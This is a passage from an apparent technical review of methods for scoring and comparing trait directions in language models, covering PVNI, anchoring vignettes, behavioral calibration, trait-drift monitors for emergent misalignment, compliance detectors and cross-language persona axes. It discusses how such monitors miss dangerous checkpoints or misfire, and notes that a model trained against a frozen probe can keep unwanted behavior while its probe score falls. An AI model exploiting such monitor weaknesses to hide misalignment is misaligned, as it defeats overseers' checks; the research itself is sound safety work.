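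| Trait | s_neg | s_pos | PVNI score | Implied coefficient | Midpoint of extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.5 | 98.0 | 83.35 | 0.49 | 83.75 |
| Conscientiousness | 74.0 | 99.0 | 87.55 | 0.54 | 86.50 |
| Extraversion | 15.0 | 75.5 | 42.90 | 0.46 | 45.25 |
| Agreeableness | 80.5 | 98.5 | 93.40 | 0.72 | 89.50 |
| Neuroticism | 14.0 | 64.5 | 36.60 | 0.45 | 39.25 |

Four of the five coefficients are close to 0.5. Setting all five to exactly 0.5, which means ignoring the neutral activations, would change each score by at most 4 points.

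This weakens the main evidence that the method is valid. Ma and colleagues correlated each model's five PVNI scores with its five judged open-answer scores and found r = 0.948 for Qwen. The midpoints in the table correlate with the same judged scores at r = 0.947. Almost all of the agreement therefore comes from the judge's ratings of the extremes, and the activations add practically nothing.

The correlation also does not measure differences in level. Llama's was even higher, at 0.990, yet its neuroticism score was 32.07 with PVNI and 12.06 with judged answers. Rewording cannot explain this 20-point gap, because the standard deviations were only 1.13 and 3.10. Across the three models, neuroticism scores ranged from 32 to 37 with PVNI and from 12 to 29 with judged answers. A coefficient that stays near the middle of the range could produce this pattern, and it would hide real differences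 between models. The two methods also rank Qwen and Llama in opposite order on extraversion.

Judged answers changed much more with the questions, so they are not necessarily right either. But PVNI's smaller spread does not mean its level is closer to the truth.

### Extremes that differ between models

The same instruction may shift two models by different amounts. PVNI's final score accounts for this by rating each model's extremes separately, provided that both extremes exist and the prompts have made them differ.

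Sometimes a model won't produce one of the extremes. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted directions for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When "evil" appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any examples, so there was nothing to average for the promoted extreme. Qwen3-8B did produce examples.

Other traits are already near their maximum. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if the model scores at least 70 without intervention and the strongest steering adds no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Among 19 general traits, 3 were natural in Qwen3-8B and 7 in gpt-oss-20b. The neutral state for such a trait could lie at or beyond the promoted extreme. Clipping would then turn coefficients of 1.05 and 1.4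 into 1, so two models with those coefficients and the same s_pos would tie even though their activations differ.

The extremes can also be too close together. Qwen's agreeableness ranges only from 80.5 to 98.5, so the judge still rates its suppressed answers as very agreeable. Other studies exclude weak contrasts. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which also used a Qwen 2.5 7B model and GPT-4.1-mini, kept a pair of responses only if the promoted one scored at least 50 and the suppressed one below 50. In PVNI, Qwen's average suppressed score is above 50 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) kept a trait only if enough prompt pairs had a gap of at least 50 points. In Qwen, only extraversion and neuroticism have an average gap that large.

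A weak contrast also makes the axis's meaning less certain. If both sets of answers are agreeable, v_p may mostly reflect another difference between the prompts, such as formality. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) extracted directions for Llama-3-8B using prompts written by various language models. With prompts from a small Qwen model, steering scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 for prompting for the trait. This is evidence that the directions are usable, but it doesn't show where the extremes are.

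Even with a strong contrast, one trait's direction can overlap with another's. An extraversion score may then include some agreeableness, and perhaps more in one model than in another. In the January preprint, Ma and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say PVNI can measure it. They suggest that future work could address it by estimating several traits jointly.

### A neutral state off the line

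Interpolation assumes that the neutral state lies near the straight line between the extremes, but it may not. Both extreme prompts are instructions to play a character, and the neutral prompt may not be, so the neutral state could differ from both extremes in ways unrelated to the trait.

The coefficient cannot detect this. With extremes at (0, 0) and (4, 0), a neutral state at (2, 0) gets a coefficient of 0.5, and so does one at (2, 10), although it is far from the line. The leftover distance is easy to calculate:

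distance from the line = ‖v_n − coef × v_p‖, using the coefficient before clipping

Comparing it with the length of v_p would show how well the assumption holds in each model, but Ma and colleagues do not report it.

The preprint acknowledges that the assumption can fail if a trait's effects are curved or depend strongly on context. To address this, the authors clip the coefficient and average over prompt sets, but they say this does not guarantee calibration. Clipping handles a neutral state beyond either end of the line, but it has no effect on one far to the side. The authors also propose using more than two anchors, which could trace a curve. The version published in July does not mention this limitation.

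PVNI also requires ratings to rise evenly along the line. If a model's answers halfway between extremes of 10 and 90 would be rated 20, PVNI would give them 50. The paper's linear theory doesn't guarantee an even rise. It assumes that a trait score changes almost linearly for small shifts along the direction, with an error that can grow with the square of the shift, but the shift between two opposite personas may not be small. The theory also assumes that adding v_p brings the score close to its maximum. Adding v_p to the average suppressed activation gives exactly the average promoted one, yet the judge rated Qwen's promoted neuroticism only 64.5.

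Rating the neutral answers as well would test the interpolation directly. If PVNI predicts 43, a rating of 43 would show that the interpolation is accurate at that point, while a rating of 59 would show that at least one assumption is wrong for that model.

### A judge that is fair to both models

Ma and colleagues accept that the judge's preferences can affect the absolute scores. They reply that PVNI uses the judge only for the extremes and takes the coefficient from the model's activations. They add that their main claim is lower variance across prompts, and they do not claim that the absolute scores are independent of the judge.

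That is a reasonable defense of the stability result, but it does not help with comparisons. If the judge rates both of a model's extremes d points too high, the error goes straight into the final score:

(s_neg + d) + coef × (s_pos − s_neg) = score + d

Suppose the judge is biased toward model B's style and rates B 5 points too high. Without this bias, B's extremes would have been 25 and 75, its score would have been 47.5, and model A would have ranked first. If the judge rated every model 5 points too high, the ranking would not change.

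Self-grading is an obvious source of such a bias. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a judge from a different provider so that Haiku, an Anthropic model, would not grade its own responses. PVNI's judge also came from outside the three tested model families. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to judge both Qwen3-8B and itself, so they checked it against GPT-4.1-mini on steered answers from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For evil, hallucination and sycophancy, the two judges' ratings followed similar curves as steering increased. This makes a gross failure of the judge unlikely, but the check could not show whether gpt-oss-20b favors its own answers, because it included none of them.

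### Shared items in school tests

Exam boards face a similar problem when two groups of students take different versions of a test. A higher average may mean that the group is more able or that its version was easier. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes a design in which both groups also answer a shared set of questions, called an anchor test. *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods* (2013) explains that performance on the shared questions gives an estimate of the groups' difference in ability, which can then be separated from the versions' difference in difficulty.

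For example, suppose one class averages 60 on version X and another averages 70 on version Y. Both average 14 out of 20 on the shared questions, which suggests that the classes are equally able and that version Y was about 10 points easier. Without the shared questions, the gap could just as well have come from a difference in ability between the classes.

The shared questions must work the same way in both groups, which is the measurement invariance described in the previous section. The versions must also measure the same thing. Dorans et al. (2014), in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, note that a test score may combine many skills, as long as both scores represent the same combination. Shared questions also don't determine which adjustment method to use. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 techniques on data from 1,000 real exams because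 there was no consensus on which works best under which conditions.

Two models' internal scales resemble the two versions of the test. PVNI gives both models the same prompts but sets each model's scale using the activations from that model's own answers. The two scales have no response with a fixed trait level in common, and only the judge's ratings connect them.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a method that is even closer to PVNI. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns. The respondents then used the same scale to rate several invented people, described in anchoring vignettes. One invented person, Moses, lacks clean water, cannot vote and "suffers in silence". Moses has the same amount of say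 whoever rates him, so differences in his ratings show how people use the scale differently.

In the simplest version, a respondent gives himself a rating of y and gives two vignettes ratings of z₁ and z₂. If the vignettes' true levels are set at 0 and 1, the respondent's own level is:

level = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

This is PVNI's coefficient, with the projections of the neutral, suppressed and promoted states in place of y, z₁ and z₂. If the vignettes have true levels θ₁ and θ₂ instead, the formula becomes:

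level = θ₁ + (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁) × (θ₂ − θ₁)

Replacing θ₁ and θ₂ with s_neg and s_pos gives PVNI's final score. The important difference is that King's vignettes are the same for all respondents, while in PVNI each model has its own extremes and a judge finds their levels.

The correction can reverse a ranking. King and colleagues surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw ratings, the Chinese respondents reported more political say than the Mexicans, whose country had recently voted its ruling party out of office. But about 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's, and after the correction the Mexicans ranked higher.

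The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that respondents use the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. It would fail if respondents who felt inferior to the people in the vignettes held themselves to a stricter standard for "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence means that all respondents understand the level in a vignette the same way, apart from random error.

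King and colleagues also discuss an older method, the self-anchoring scale, in which respondents name the most extreme examples they can think of and place themselves between them. They warn that it often lowers reliability and that it fails if people differ in their knowledge of the extremes. PVNI's coefficient has the same weakness when one model can play an extreme character and another can't or won't. The judge's ratings are meant to correct for this, as a medical test can check people's ratings of their own health. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009) calls such outside standards external anchors. A judge is a weaker standard than a medical test because its ratings need validation.

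### Texts that every model reads

The equivalent of a vignette for language models would be a set of responses with known trait levels. The experimenter would run each model over the same responses, record the activations and use their projections as z₁ and z₂. This is technically easy. *Persona Vectors in Games* already records activations by running a model over finished responses, and the same procedure works on text from any source.

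Suppose human raters give two texts sycophancy levels of 20 and 80. In model A, the texts project to 2 and 8, and the model's neutral answers project to 5. That is halfway between the two texts, so A's level is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50. In model B, the texts project to 100 and 400, and the neutral answers project to 220. That is 40% of the way from the first text to the second, so B's level is 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

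With shared texts, θ₁ and θ₂ are the same for every model, so the coefficient and the final score always rank models in the same order, and the reversal in the earlier example could not occur. A rating error would also matter less. If the raters scored both texts 5 points too high, every model's level would rise by 5 and the ranking would stay the same.

Most work on trait directions, including PVNI, *Neural Transparency* and the audit by Zeng and colleagues, uses anchors that the tested model writes itself. Zeng and colleagues also used shared texts, but only to compare judges. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) comes closer to the shared design. It places a language model's survey answers on a scale by their distance from fixed anchor statements in an embedding space, where vectors represent the meaning of texts. Statements in natural, behavioral language worked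 much better than formal survey wording. But this method compares the texts that models write, so it does not put their activations on a common scale.

Self-written anchors do have the advantage of coming from the same activity as the neutral answers, since the model writes both. A model that reads someone else's flattery may represent it strongly without being inclined to flatter, and an unfamiliar writing style may also shift its activations. This is again a problem of response consistency, because the projection must respond to a text's trait level in the same way as it responds to the model's own behavior.

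Additional texts could test part of this. A text rated 50 should fall halfway between the texts rated 20 and 80 in both models. If it falls halfway in A but near the 80 text in B, the raters' scale isn't linear in B's activations. A second test would apply the same fixed scale to human-scored answers that each model wrote itself. If the scale places B's answers 10 points too high but A's correctly, the models differ in how their activations while reading relate to their activations while writing, and the shared texts alone cannot make their levels comparable.

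## Calibrating readouts against observed behavior

To check a scale against a model's own answers, a researcher needs activations and behavior from the same model. With enough of these pairs, the researcher can also build the scale from them. This calibration fits the relation between readout and behavior to many observed points, whereas PVNI draws a straight line between two judged extremes.

### Fitting behavior to projections

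The simplest way to do this is regression:

1. Put a model into many states that behave differently, for example by saving checkpoints during finetuning.
2. In each state, record the projection and measure the behavior with a test.
3. Fit a function that predicts the behavior from the projection.
4. Try the function on states, or on whole models, that played no part in the fit.

Suppose three checkpoints of model A have projections of 1, 2 and 3 and flatter the user in 10%, 20% and 30% of test answers. Three checkpoints of model B have projections of 60, 70 and 80 and flatter at the same three rates. The fitted lines are:

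A: rate = 10 × projection

B: rate = projection − 50

A new checkpoint of A with a readout of 2.5 then has a predicted rate of 25%, and a new checkpoint of B with a readout of 65 has a predicted rate of 15%. The slope corrects for differences in unit and the intercept for differences in zero point, so the two predictions are on the same scale.

But fitting B's line required behavioral tests of B, and anyone who has those can compare the models without reading activations. The fit saves work only if it predicts behavior in states that nobody has tested. It would save far more if a function fitted on some models also worked on a new one. In this example, A's line does not work on B, because it predicts a flattery rate of 650% for B's checkpoint.

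### Seven directions and one misalignment rate

Finetuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior far outside that subject. For example, a model trained on harmful medical advice may also recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Because repeating behavioral tests throughout training is expensive, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to predict emergent misalignment from activations in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*.

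They used LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Before finetuning, they extracted seven trait directions from each model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), sycophancy and confidence. They then finetuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. At each checkpoint the model read 115 neutral prompts on technical, ethical, emotional, casual and adversarial topics, and the experimenters averaged its activations at the last prompt token. For each trait they calculated the drift:

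drift = (h · d − h₀ · d) / ‖h₀‖

Here h is the average activation at the checkpoint, h₀ is the average before finetuning, and d is the trait direction, scaled to length one. Subtracting h₀ · d sets the model's starting score to zero. Dividing by ‖h₀‖ expresses the change as a fraction of the model's typical activation length, which varied about 80-fold among the models.

Each checkpoint also answered 72 open-ended questions. GPT-4o rated the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and the misalignment rate is the share of usable answers rated below 30. Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous if its rate exceeds 6%. They fitted three kinds of function from the seven drifts to this rate, separately for each model:

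- Ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of the drifts and keeps the weights small.
- A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts checkpoints into groups by their drifts and predicts the group's average rate.
- Gradient boosting adds up small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before it.

The fits used 624 checkpoints of models finetuned on four datasets. The test used 468 checkpoints of the same models finetuned on three other datasets, and 217 of those were dangerous. The random forest missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. Gradient boosting missed 2.3% and raised false alarms on 11.6%, while ridge regression missed 16.6% and raised false alarms on 21.1%.

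Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The random forest reached 0.989 and ridge regression 0.936.

The choice of traits mattered. The same kind of forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for traits such as humor, formality and verbosity, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. A single direction for "evil", extracted with the method of Chen and colleagues, missed only 3.7% but wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe checkpoints.

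To test whether the monitor detects danger or merely change, Nghiem and colleagues finetuned each model once on reckless answers to prompts about extreme sports and once on careful answers to the same prompts. In LLaMA, the careful answers caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones. But the forest predicted a misalignment rate of 3.4% after the careful answers and 16.3% after the reckless ones, so its predictions do not depend only on the amount of drift.

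### Good alarms, wrong order

The same experiment also lets us compare models, although the monitor was not built for that. The table gives the models' misalignment rates after finetuning on the reckless answers.

| Model | Observed rate | Rate predicted by the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 14.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 6.4% |

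Mistral was the most misaligned of the four models, but the predictions ranked it third. Variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% intervals for Mistral and LLaMA do not overlap in either column. Although each forest was trained on its own model's behavior and gave its output in percent, the forests underestimated high rates by different amounts. These errors make the predictions unusable for ranking models whose rates are all well above 6%, though they do not matter for an alarm set at that level.

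Part of the underestimation may come from how a forest makes predictions. It averages rates from the calibration data, so its prediction can never exceed the highest of them. In an extreme case, Nghiem and colleagues removed all harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from the fit, which left Qwen and Gemma with no calibration checkpoint above 6%. Their forests could not predict a higher rate, so they missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test. Mistral's forest still had 65 dangerous examples from other datasets and missed only 1.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

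The low error rates in the main test depend on which datasets went into the fit. Two of the three test datasets contained bad professional or financial advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. With each calibration dataset left out in turn, the forest's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe checkpoints) was only 71.7%. Without the medical advice, it missed every dangerous medical-advice checkpoint in Qwen and Gemma. Adding the extreme-sports data made up for much of this, and a fit with that data but no advice data missed 7.6% of the dangerous advice checkpoints.

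The traits that mattered most also differed between models. Removing honesty hurt the predictions more than removing any other trait in Mistral, but honesty ranked sixth of seven in LLaMA and Qwen. The median correlation between the models' rankings of the traits was 0.04. In questionnaire terms, the loadings differ between models, so one set of weights cannot suit all of them.

### Two models left out of the fit

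Nghiem and colleagues tested whether calibration carries over to a new model by fitting functions on the four original models and applying them to Qwen 2.5 14B and Phi-4, which both have 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they also fitted functions on each new model's own calibration runs. In the table, "Fixed" means an alarm threshold of 6%, and "Retuned" means the threshold with the fewest misses among those with at most 10% false alarms.

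| Model tested | Fitted on | Function | AUROC | Missed, fixed | False alarms, fixed | Retuned threshold | Missed, retuned | False alarms, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | itself | Random forest | 0.930 | 16.4% | 0% | 3.5% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 14B | itself | Ridge | 0.954 | 30.9% | 0% | 5.0% | 12.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 14B | other models | Random forest | 0.832 | 100% | 0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 0% |
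| Qwen 14B | other models | Gradient boosting | 0.722 | 94.5% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 78.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 14B | other models | Ridge | 0.936 | 34.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| Phi-4 | itself | Random forest | 0.996 | 0% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Phi-4 | other models | Random forest | 0.992 | 0% | 7.4% | 7.5% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Phi-4 | other models | Ridge | 0.989 | 0% | 14.7% | 7.5% | 0% | 7.4% |

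The random forest missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints in the original models but all 55 in Qwen 14B. Lowering its threshold catches more than half of those 55, so much of the failure came from the threshold. The rest came from how the forest ranked the checkpoints, which changing the threshold can't fix. Ridge regression was the weakest method on the original models, but on Qwen 14B it did almost as well with the other models' data as with Qwen 14B's own. Because it computes only a weighted sum, it may have less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of the four original models.

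Similarity to the models used in the fit did not predict success. Qwen 14B has a smaller sibling among them and Phi-4 does not, but Phi-4 was the easy case. Two new models are too few to show what does predict success. Anyone with a third model would need to test its behavior to find out which of the two it resembles. The retuned thresholds also need behavioral tests, because the authors already knew the correct answers when they chose them.

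Calibration can also fail when finetuning starts from a model that is already misaligned. In such runs, the original monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint at every threshold from 5% to 30%. A likely cause is that the drift formula subtracts the starting model's readout, so a misaligned starting model scores zero, just as a harmless one does. Recalibrating on these runs did not solve the problem, and the new monitor flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%.

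### Calibrating with a known dose

Regression relies on differences in behavior that happen to arise. An experimenter can also create them by steering with a known amount of a trait direction and recording the change in judge score. Adding α times the direction v to an activation raises its projection onto v by α‖v‖, so the judge's response gives a conversion rate:

points per unit = change in judge score / (α‖v‖)

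Suppose v has length 4 in model A and length 40 in model B, and adding it once raises the judge score by 20 points in both. One unit of projection then corresponds to 5 points in A and 0.5 points in B. The experimenter also needs a judge score for the unsteered model to find the zero point of the scale.

Unlike regression, steering shows that the direction affects the behavior. But the added vector may also change fluency or other traits, so a naturally occurring difference of the same size along that direction may not have the same effect. The conversion rate from activation to judge score will also fall as the score nears 100.

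Zeng and colleagues used dose-response curves to sort their 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered with 0 to 2.5 times each model's own trait direction, in steps of 0.5, at several layers. The gain is the judge score at the highest dose minus the score at zero, averaged over the layers. Natural traits, as in the previous section, combine a baseline (the unsteered score) of at least 70 with a gain of at most 10. The other two labels are:

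- Steerable: the baseline is below 70 and the gain at least 10, with scores that rise with the dose in at least one layer.
- Intractable: the baseline is below 70 and the gain at most 10, or the prompts produce no usable contrast.

The counts below are in the order steerable, natural, intractable.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
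| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the table omits "evil", for which that model refused to write examples.

### What the labels can compare

The 17 clinician traits describe how a therapist might behave, and both models have the same number of them under each label. The same six traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, are natural in both. Each model has one intractable trait, but not the same one, so the other 15 traits have the same label in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the traits as desirable, including all six natural ones. This is good evidence that both models behave like considerate clinicians by default, though it relies on one expert.

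The two models may still differ in how empathetic they are, because baselines of 71 and 98 both count as natural if the gain is small, and baselines of 5 and 65 can both count as steerable. Despite the matching counts, the mean gain was 18.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 11.6 in gpt-oss-20b. That difference is hard to interpret because a dose of 2.5 means 2.5 times each model's own direction, and the two directions may represent contrasts of different strength.

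The labels also depend little on the activations. Zeng and colleagues predicted the labels without steering, mainly by checking whether the baseline score reached 70. This gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The labels therefore mostly compare how the judge rated unsteered answers, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers.

At a gain cutoff of 10, Qwen3-8B has 16 steerable generic traits and gpt-oss-20b has 7. The exact counts depend on the cutoff, since moving it to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels per model, but Qwen3-8B had more steerable generic traits at all three cutoffs. The comparison is exploratory, as the models also differ in family, size and training.

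An "intractable" label may reflect the extraction procedure more than the model. Zeng and colleagues extracted an "evil" direction from a finetuned variant of gpt-oss-20b that was willing to write the examples. Adding this direction to the original model raised its evil score as high as 61.6. A "natural" label can also mislead. Steering gpt-oss-20b toward humor lowered its humor score by an average of 27.4 points, so the extracted direction did not work as a scale for humor at the doses used. The study still lists humor among the model's natural traits because it counts any trait with a gain below 10 points as natural, even if the score falls.

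### Why a good ranking can have a wrong threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score s becomes k·s + m, with k positive, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of τ has to move to k·τ + m to flag the same checkpoints. For example, if safe checkpoints score 1, 2 and 3 and dangerous ones score 6, 7 and 8, the AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 5 separates the two groups. The AUROC is still 1 after adding 10 to every original score or dividing every original score by 10, but a threshold of 5 then flags every checkpoint in the first case and none in the second.

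In the extreme-sports experiment, ridge regression was fitted separately to Mistral and Qwen 2.5 7B, with an alarm threshold of 6% for both. In Mistral, it raised false alarms on all 45 safe checkpoints despite an AUROC of 1.000. In Qwen, it missed all 8 dangerous checkpoints despite an AUROC of 0.993.

Smaller changes can shift the threshold within one model. When Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the prompts that define the seven directions, the forest's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed at the 6% threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. When they finetuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, the AUROC was still 0.931, but the forest missed 21.7%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% would have reduced this to 8.9%. Drift built up over about 60 training steps with LoRA and leveled off within 10 steps without it, so the same drift no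 longer corresponded to the same misalignment rate.

### One direction across many domains

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a direction on new kinds of text in a single model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activation on texts that follow a rule and its mean activation on texts that break it. They used eleven datasets about regulation, professional conduct or content safety, fitting the direction on ten and testing it on the eleventh, until they had tested it on each dataset once.

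The average AUROC on the held-out dataset was 0.728, compared with 0.557 for random directions that went through the same selection procedure and 0.849 for directions fitted on the test dataset's own domain. Some of the ranking therefore carried over, but the threshold did not. When a threshold meant to catch 95% of violations was fixed using other domains, the false-alarm rate rose to between 77% and 94%.

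Retuning the threshold helps only if the direction still separates the two groups. When Sadhu and colleagues fitted the direction only on compliance data and tested it on safety data, the AUROC was 0.55, and the reverse gave 0.48. Both are about chance level, so adjusting the scale or threshold would not have fixed the readout.

The audit found the same split in guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen text for violations. It measured their performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most violations and raises few false alarms. At its original threshold, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.158 on the compliance texts. Ten labeled pairs were enough to find a threshold that raised it to 0.804. Llama Guard 3's F1 rose only from 0.265 to 0.580, because it ranked the texts less accurately (its AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.908 for Qwen3Guard). Changing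 the threshold doesn't change the AUROC, so a detector's performance at its shipped threshold can be a poor guide to how well it ranks texts.

A good ranking and a good threshold don't establish what a direction measures. Across 20 regulatory domains, the compliance direction had a mean AUROC of 0.952 when the text included the rule and 0.955 when Sadhu and colleagues deleted it, so it does not measure whether the case breaks the stated rule. A sentiment direction fitted on movie reviews reached 0.914 on the same texts. Any readout that correlates with the behavior in the calibration data can pass calibration, so readouts from two models could both pass while depending on different cues.

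### One model in 31 languages

Translating the prompts is enough to change all three properties of a scale. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. This axis is the direction from the model's average activation when it plays other characters to its average activation when it answers the same questions without a role. The earlier paper *The Assistant Axis* extracted it only in English.

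The cosine between the English direction and those for the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two separate extractions in English had a cosine of 0.969, and two in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886. If English and Swahili shared one true direction and differed only by this sampling noise, their cosine should be about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93, so noise cannot explain the observed value of 0.378.

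The differences correspond to the amount of text available in each language. Yoo and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive. They also repeated the extraction with the persona-vector method, and the last column gives the length of those vectors.

| Share of web pages | Languages besides English | Mean cosine with English | Answers fully in role | Mean persona-vector length |
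|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% | 17.5 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% | 13.1 |
| Below 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% | 8.9 |

The shorter vectors mean that the default and role-playing states are closer together in languages with less text. A drop of 5 in the projection covers more than half of that distance in the lowest group and less than a third in the highest. The judge accepted fewer role-played answers in the lowest group, but the trends in direction and length remained with all the answers included.

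Activation capping is a safety method that raises any projection below a set minimum to that minimum. When the minimum is calibrated in English, the model's default state in English lies above it, so capping leaves that state alone. The default states in all 30 other languages lie below it, so capping would change the model's ordinary state in each of them, most of all in languages with little text.

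Yoo and colleagues take the low projections to mean that the default state in those languages is closer to role-playing. Some of the gap could instead come from using the English axis to measure other languages. At layer 32, where they measured the cosines, a shift of 10 units along Swahili's own axis changes the projection onto the English axis by only 3.78. Language may also add an offset, unrelated to the assistant character, to every activation. A low projection on the English axis is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

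Chinese is the exception to the trend. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English direction, the lowest among languages with a lot of text, but it is the longest of all 31 directions, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English. The default state in Chinese is also closer to the assistant end of the English direction than in any other non-English language. A language can therefore score high on another language's direction even when its own direction is quite different.

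GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no native speaker checked them, so poor translations may account for some of the differences. The correlation between a language's share of web pages and its cosine with English was 0.774 in Qwen3-32B, 0.834 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.482 in Llama 3.3 70B. The language effect varies between models, so two readouts calibrated to match in English could differ in Hindi even if each model behaved the same way in both languages.

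## Reusing a trait direction across checkpoints of one model

Two checkpoints of one model are the easiest pair to compare. Training starts from the parent checkpoint's weights and changes them in small steps, so each coordinate of the child's residual stream corresponds to the same coordinate in the parent's. Rotating the whole stream would break this correspondence without changing the model's behavior, but ordinary training has no step that does this. A researcher can therefore score the child's activations on the parent's trait direction without a map between the two models.

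Checkpoints that share coordinates may still not share a scale, because training can shift the average activation, lengthen all activations, or move the trait to another direction in the same space.

### The parent's direction or a new one

There are two ways to score a later checkpoint. One keeps the parent's direction fixed, and the other repeats the extraction at every checkpoint. Let h₀ and h₁ be the mean activations of parent and child on the same texts, and let u₀ and u₁ be their own trait directions, scaled to length one. The two procedures measure these changes:

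fixed: h₁ · u₀ − h₀ · u₀

re-extracted: h₁ · u₁ − h₀ · u₀

The re-extracted change is the fixed change plus a second term:

h₁ · u₁ − h₀ · u₀ = (h₁ − h₀) · u₀ + h₁ · (u₁ − u₀)

The second term comes entirely from replacing the direction, and it can be large even if the activations have not changed. In the table below, the parent has activation (3, 4) and direction (1, 0), so its score is 3. Each arrow points from the parent's score to the child's.

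| | Child's activation | Child's direction | Both on parent's direction | Both on child's direction | Each on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | (5, 4) | (1, 0) | 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 |
| Child 2 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 3 → 5 |
| Child 3 | (3, 6) | (0, 1) | 3 → 3 | 4 → 6 | 3 → 6 |

Child 1 moved along the old direction. Child 2 did not move, but its score on its own direction rose as much as child 1's because the direction turned. In child 3, training moved the trait to the second coordinate and raised its level there. Measuring along the fixed direction does not detect this change. Re-extracting the direction gives a rise of 3, of which only 2 come from movement along the new direction.

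A fixed direction is least reliable when training uses it as a target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behavior persists, so it also tests probes that are updated as the model trains. Re-extracting the direction from a checkpoint requires examples that the checkpoint may not write. If it doesn't, a direction from a related model can sometimes be used instead.

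### Four traits through the pretraining of OLMo-3

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, which answers as an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows trait directions through both stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public intermediate checkpoints. The study uses 17 pretraining checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens, nine of them from before 100 billion tokens, and covers four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

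Base models have not learned to follow system prompts, so the researchers changed the usual extraction method. They described a character, Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite, and let the model continue a sentence about him, such as what he would do if he found a neighbor's wallet. They used five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations. GPT-4.1-mini rated each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the difference of means included only continuations that passed a threshold of 50 on both.

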